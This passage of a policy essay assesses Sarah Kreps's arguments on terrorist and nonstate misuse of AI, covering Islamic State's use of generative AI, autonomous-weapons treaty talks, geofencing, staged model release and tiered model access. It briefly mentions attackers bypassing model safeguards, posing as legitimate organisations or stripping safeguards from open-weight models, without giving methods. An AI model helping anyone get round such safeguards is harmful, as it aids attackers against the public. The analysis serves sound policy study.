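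The examples of nonstate disinformation that Kreps gave in 2021 also showed little use of AI. She mentioned two militant groups in India that had used fake videos and photos to incite violence, without saying that AI had made any of them. Her example of AI-powered targeting was Russia's Internet Research Agency in the 2016 US election, which is closer to state interference than to terrorism. Most recorded uses of generative AI by terrorists came after her report.

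### What terrorists have done with generative AI

Broekaert and Clarke first saw Islamic State supporters using generative AI for propaganda images around 2023. That August, an unofficial media outlet that supports the group published advice on using ChatGPT safely. After Islamic State's attack on Crocus City Hall in Moscow in March 2024, a supporter circulated an AI-generated news bulletin about it. Other supporters argued over whether their religion allowed them to use these tools. Later videos blurred the artificial newsreader's face, apparently to respect a ban on creating lifelike beings.

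In June 2025, Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan told readers of its magazine that using AI was a personal religious duty. The publisher soon retracted the phrase, though not the article. The magazine's advice was mostly banal, including a suggestion to ask a chatbot for business ideas, such as modest fashion.

Broekaert and Clarke find little evidence that any of this has increased the group's audience, recruitment or violence. They add that even a handful of extra recruits could matter, which is fair, since a terrorist attack may need only one person.

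Attack planning is more worrying, and the public evidence is patchy. In April 2025, police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old inspired by Islamic State. Investigators found no imminent plot, but his ChatGPT logs contained violent fantasies and questions about explosives. CSIS describes a more serious case, in which Indian investigators reportedly allege that the main accused in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi, who was linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making an explosive device. The allegation comes from a charge sheet and doesn't establish how much ChatGPT added to what YouTube already offered.

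A CSIS brief describes terrorist groups as "capable adopters" of technology that others have developed. It says they are usually cautious, because a failed experiment can expose a network or waste scarce money, and guns and bombs already work. They pick up a new tool once it is cheap and common. CSIS therefore expects AI's effect to be cumulative, making low-level attackers modestly more competent. It also expects AI to help the authorities looking for them.

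This reading rests mainly on the history of terrorism and a few recent cases. One website hosted 368,944 downloadable text-generation models in May 2026. That is good evidence that such models are available, which was Kreps's point in 2021, but it doesn't show how many terrorists have downloaded one.

Broekaert and Clarke rely much more on direct observation of Islamic State's media outlets and supporters' channels. They object to assuming that terrorists will always adopt a technology quickly and outrun the authorities. On their evidence, AI makes the worst cases more severe, but makes likelier ones, such as propaganda and operational planning, only moderately more severe. In one discussion they observed, supporters suggested that a chatbot could write code for an attack drone, but nobody shared working code.

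Despite the title of their article, Broekaert and Clarke are in some ways more worried than CSIS. They think terrorist groups must innovate to survive and that early failures are part of learning, and they consider it almost certain that more attackers inspired by Islamic State will ask chatbots for advice. They also differ from CSIS on who has been experimenting. CSIS says that the Afghan branch has reportedly run AI training for its propagandists since 2023, and credits the branch with the Crocus bulletins. Broekaert and Clarke attribute the bulletin they describe to a supporter and expect AI to feature in the branch's future classes, which would mean that the organisation has been slower to adopt AI than its supporters.

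Both assessments say that a lack of know-how limits attackers. Islamic State's car bombs got worse towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died. A chatbot can explain a manual and answer follow-up questions, but it cannot replace years of practice or keep an inexperienced attacker calm under pressure.

The small number of known plots is weak reassurance, because many foiled plots never become public. And by April 2026, some Islamic State supporters were recommending models that run on a person's own computer, so that no company would see the questions. Terrorists' use of AI could therefore grow without companies detecting more cases.

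## Would her proposed countermeasures work?

Kreps rejects bans and suggests narrower measures. Most of them would hinder a careless or poorly equipped attacker more than a determined one. She does not propose limiting who can use the most capable AI models, although OpenAI tried a version of this with GPT-2 while she was working with the company.

### Her case against bans

Kreps quickly dismisses a ban on all AI because civilian uses, such as voice assistants, are so widespread, though she names nobody who wants one. She considers bans on "unacceptable" uses, those that clearly threaten people's safety, livelihoods or rights, too vague to stop AI from spreading. That wording comes from the European Union's 2021 proposal for an AI law, which was less vague than she suggests because it listed the practices it would prohibit, such as social scoring by public authorities. But the proposal was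 aimed at companies and public bodies, so a terrorist group would have had little reason to care how precise it was.

Her more serious argument concerns autonomous weapons. Many governments want these weapons for themselves but not for others, and Kreps compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Suppose two rival states can each build the weapons. If neither builds, each gets a payoff of 3. If both build, each gets 1, because they have paid for an arms race and neither is ahead. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other state does, each does better by building (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both build and get 1 instead of 3.

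Kreps describes the problem slightly differently, writing that states might have an incentive to build the weapons unless all of them agree to abide by a ban. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would have that incentive even if everyone else complied. If building alone were worth only 2 in the example, each state would prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Reliable inspections could then make a ban work.

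But it is hard to see how inspections could be reliable. An inspector looking at a Kargu-2 drone could not tell whether its owner would use its manual or autonomous mode in a war. Michael O'Hanlon makes the related point that computers lack the large and distinctive physical footprint that makes some other weapons easier to control. He was replying to Kyle Chan in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of American and Chinese essays that Brookings published in January 2026.

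A ban on autonomous weapons would not bind the groups Kreps worries about, even if states obeyed it. She and Li argued in their 2022 Brookings commentary that a ban would increase those groups' advantage, because only states would give up the weapons. This is true only if the groups can get autonomous weapons without a state's help. States would also keep all their other weapons.

Kreps's remaining objection to a ban on autonomous weapons is that they might spare civilians, since tired or emotional soldiers may make more mistakes than a machine. Her example is the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whose wife was sitting next to him and survived. But a person fired that shot remotely, so the case supports precise weapons under human control, which the ban would still allow. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in 2026 is evidence against her claim. One case on each side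 settles little, but any benefit depends on the operator wanting to spare civilians, and many of the groups in her report do not.

### Where the UN talks stood at the end of 2026

When Kreps was writing, 28 governments had proposed a ban on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia were blocking any binding agreement, and they still were five years later. Countries discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 states have ratified. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

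Support for controls was broad. In October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). When members of the CCW met in Geneva in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to prevent the "use and spread" of autonomous weapons (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'*, 2026). He had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations.

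The conference missed it. On 21 November its members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries backed the move, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a more detailed account of the final night. Most states had wanted to negotiate a binding protocol, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced it, and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Løvold writes for a newsletter run by Lex International, an advocacy group that has criticised the outcome, but ABC News describes much the same result.

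So Kreps was right that a ban was politically unlikely. Because nobody has tried a ban, the failure is weaker evidence for her other claim, that a ban would do little even if states adopted one. Løvold thinks the states that want rules must now pursue them outside the convention. That would get around the veto, but the resulting treaty would probably not bind the United States or Russia.

### What a ban on states could still do

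A ban that applies to states can also affect groups that never sign it, by cutting off their suppliers. Zheng Lefeng, another contributor to the US-China collection, describes how this happened with nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly addressed states, but it helped produce a system that also kept the technology from terrorists. Governments controlled the critical materials and had to regulate companies and individuals on their territory. The major powers also agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable.

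Kreps uses similar reasoning herself. She hopes that democratic countries will develop ethical norms that hinder exports of harmful AI from states to nonstate groups. If an informal norm can reduce those exports, a treaty with export rules presumably could too, perhaps by more. She can reasonably think that a treaty is harder to get. But if terrorists would not adopt her norms either, their refusal to sign a ban cannot be a decisive objection to it.

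How much a ban would help depends on where a group gets its weapons. Groups with ties to Iran carried out more than half of the drone attacks in Haugstvedt's data, and Libya's Kargu-2s came from Turkey. If Iran and Turkey respected a ban, it might keep autonomous versions from their clients. It would do much less to restrain Myanmar's resistance groups, which rely on commercial components and improvised production. Zheng warns that the nuclear experience does not transfer directly to AI because models, data and computing power are spread across civilian firms and are often beyond effective state oversight.

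Suppliers like Iran are also among the least likely to honour a ban. The norms Kreps wants democracies to develop have the same weakness, since the governments most willing to arm nonstate groups would not write those norms.

### Restrictions built into drones

Kreps's most concrete proposal is geofencing, software that stops a drone from entering set areas. The drone compares its position, normally from satellite navigation, with a stored map, and will not take off inside a restricted area or fly past the edge of one. Kreps suggests protecting military bases and the homes of national leaders this way. Manufacturers would have to implement it, because they write the software.

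Manufacturers can drop geofencing if it is voluntary. DJI, the Chinese company that is the world's largest maker of consumer drones, stopped enforcing its own no-fly zones in the United States in January 2025, less than four years after Kreps recommended this kind of restriction. It switched to the Federal Aviation Administration's maps and replaced its no-fly zones with warnings that pilots can dismiss, arguing that the operator is responsible for where a drone flies. A law could require manufacturers to restore the restriction, but Kreps presents geofencing as a job for private industry.

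A determined group can also avoid geofencing by assembling its own drones from parts and choosing its own flight software, since there may then be no manufacturer to impose a map of restricted areas. Geofencing would be of limited use in a war, where the likely targets include patrols and temporary camps that aren't on any map.

A geofence could still stop a hobbyist who strays near an airport, or an attacker who buys a drone the day before and doesn't know how to alter it. That would be useful, since a lone attacker can do a lot of damage. But Kreps presents software restrictions as an answer to groups that use AI to program a drone's flight and targeting, and people who can do that are among the most likely to get around a geofence.

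### Keeping a human in the loop

Kreps also wants states to adopt the norm of keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person makes the final decision to use lethal force. Governments would have to write the rule into military practice and then follow it. She concedes that nonstate groups might not follow it. The norm would affect those groups mainly if states that rejected fully autonomous weapons also stopped building and selling them.

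The norm's wording is a problem even for states. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) calls "human-in-the-loop" a vague label that fails to capture how weapons behave. A loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target, may switch between a mode where a human decides and one where the AI does. A system that advises commanders can influence who dies without firing a weapon. Fakhrizadeh's killing would pass Kreps's test, although by her account AI guided most of the identification.

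Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose judging a weapon by what it does. They would require closer oversight of any system that depends on AI and helps decide on the use of force, whether or not a human supervises it. This standard would cover more of the weapons already in use, but it would still rely on governments to apply it to themselves.

Even rivals can agree on a norm like this. In 2024 the Chinese and American presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Zheng calls the agreement largely symbolic but thinks it could be a model for other limits on AI. But nuclear weapons are probably the easiest case, because neither government had much to gain from letting a machine launch them. If jamming keeps cutting the radio links to an army's drones, the army has a strong reason to let them finish an attack without human control.

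### Sheltering states and hostile propaganda

Kreps's other diplomatic measure is to pressure states that sponsor attackers or tolerate them on their territory. A government could ask such a state to prosecute the attackers, or it could sanction the state or indict the attackers itself. She raises this as a more aggressive response to disinformation, but it seems better suited to ransomware, where the victim can identify a crime and a loss.

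Pressure on a host state works only if the victim knows who attacked and the host state cares about the penalty and controls its territory. A determined group can avoid it by moving to a country that is already under heavy sanctions or has a weak government, or by hiding its origin. Chan warns that attackers may disguise an attack to look as if it came from another country, so sanctions could punish the wrong state. Seizing attackers' money can avoid some of these difficulties. In June 2021 the US Justice Department seized $2.3 million in cryptocurrency paid to DarkSide, the group suspected of the Colonial Pipeline attack.

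To counter propaganda, Kreps favours legislation drafted by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, under which the government would set out how hostile states and groups try to shape global opinion. She prefers this approach because platforms can only remove false content after it appears, and people disagree about what counts as false. A government that understood a campaign early could warn the public or publish accurate information first.

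But describing a campaign does not stop it, and propagandists can change their accounts, platforms and themes faster than a government can revise a strategy. Official warnings about fakes also conflict with Kreps's later view that general scepticism is now a bigger danger than deception. They might make people less gullible, but they could also lead them to doubt everything.

### Funding for science and engineering

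Kreps's final proposal is to fund more research and train more scientists and engineers, who could build defences and improve forensics. Congress would have to provide the money. Unlike a norm, this measure does not depend on attackers' cooperation. But attackers can adapt to the new defences or use published research themselves, so the benefit depends on defenders applying the results first.

Her example is the United States Innovation and Competition Act, which she says the Senate backed by 68 votes to 30. That was a procedural vote to limit debate on a substitute text of the bill, according to Senate Press Gallery's *Thursday, May 27, 2021* (2021). The Senate passed the bill itself on 8 June by 68 to 32, as recorded in Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Tuesday, June 8, 2021* (2021).

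The 2022 commentary contains a more important mistake. Kreps and Li wrote of the Act's "recent passage" and said it "provides" $190 billion, but the bill never became law in that form, and an authorisation only permits spending, which Congress must then approve separately. Kreps had correctly written "authorize" in 2021.

Parts of the bill did survive. Congress combined it with the core science provisions of a House bill to form the CHIPS and Science Act, according to Physics Today's *CHIPS and Science Act heads to Biden's desk* (2022). The Act passed the Senate by 64 to 33 and the House by 243 to 187 in July 2022, and President Biden signed it in August. It provided $52 billion for semiconductor production and research. According to the American Council on Education's *President Signs CHIPS and Science Act, Investing Billions in Research*, it also authorised $81 billion over five years for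 the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research outside medicine.

Much of the authorised money did not arrive. The Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update* found that 2023 funding for the foundation and two other science agencies was nearly $3 billion below the law's targets. The Trump administration proposed large research cuts for 2026, which Congress mostly rejected. The administration proposed the cuts again for 2027 and made some of them deeper, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*.

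Even full funding would have addressed the threat from terrorists and hackers only indirectly. The law mostly covered semiconductors and general science, and Kreps says only that such spending "could" also help guard against misuse of AI. She does not say which research would help, or how it would reach a hospital that cannot keep its software up to date.

### Limiting access to the models

The 2021 report does not propose restricting access to AI models, which is surprising given Kreps's experience with GPT-2. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with a small version in February and publishing the full model in November. The delay gave researchers, including Kreps, time to study possible misuse before anyone could download the full model.

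Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell made an early general case for restrictions in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023). They proposed controls on who can use certain models and for what, filters on the models' outputs, and ways to trace outputs back to a user. A restriction may block more good uses than bad ones, a problem they call the misuse-use tradeoff. They therefore favoured restrictions where the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient and the restriction can be narrow.

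Anthropic's access rules from November 2026 are close to that idea. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This lets a hospital's security team get help that Anthropic refuses to a stranger, though a legitimate researcher without an institution may be unable to get it.

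A determined group might pose as a legitimate organisation, try to bypass the safeguards or buy access from an illegal reseller, as some attackers already do. It could also wait for a good enough open-weight model. Users can remove such a model's safeguards, and its developer cannot take back copies already downloaded. Since leading open-weight models are not far behind closed ones on cyber tasks, restricting access may delay such a group by only months. The delay is useful mainly if defenders use it to find and fix weaknesses.

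Kreps returned to staged release in her 2026 Fortune essay. She now wants AI companies to consult people who study political consequences before releasing a product, and she calls GPT-2's release the closest thing she has seen to this. She writes that the goal was to bring another kind of expertise into the decision, not to stop development. She acknowledges that the companies are hiring economists, philosophers and political scientists, but she doubts that the people who build a technology are the best judges of its effects on society.

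Her historical example is Albert Einstein, who argued in 1947 that preventing atomic war required a world government. The American official who met him concluded that international politics was "clearly not his métier". The example illustrates well that a scientist can have questionable political judgment, but it does not show that political scientists predict better, and Kreps's own expectations about GPT-2 were only partly right. The case for consulting outsiders is stronger if their job is to notice possible misuses that engineers have missed, as Kreps did at the 2019 workshop. They still could not delay a release unless a company or a law gave them that power.

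### Cooperation between the United States and China

Attackers can also get around one company's or country's restrictions by using another's models. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" and proposes that the United States and China agree on common safety guidelines, including limits on what models will produce on cyber, chemical and biological topics. Since most of the best models come from these two countries, an agreement would cover a lot of the market. It would have much less effect on open-weight models unless it also covered what developers release for download.

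Chan also wants the two governments to share information about people who try to misuse AI, and to set up emergency hotlines in case an attacker tries to make one country blame the other. Sharing information could help with operations that use several companies' models. But each government would have to reveal to a rival some of what its own companies and agencies can detect, so the limited exchanges Chan envisages seem more realistic than full ones. Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor, similarly recommends starting with small, well-defined steps.

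Zheng doubts that two countries can do enough and wants them to build towards a wider agreement through the UN. O'Hanlon supports Chan's proposals but thinks they are likely to work only if the major powers stop using advanced technology against each other, which would take far more than an AI agreement.

Governments can counter some dangers without controlling the AI itself. Chan is particularly worried that nonstate actors will use AI to develop biological weapons, which are outside Kreps's three domains. Someone who designs a pathogen with an AI model still has to make it, and O'Hanlon suggests screening people who seek access to advanced tools for synthesising genetic material. Such screening could work even if the model were freely available. Hackers and propagandists have no comparable need for rare materials or equipment, so governments have fewer opportunities to stop them.
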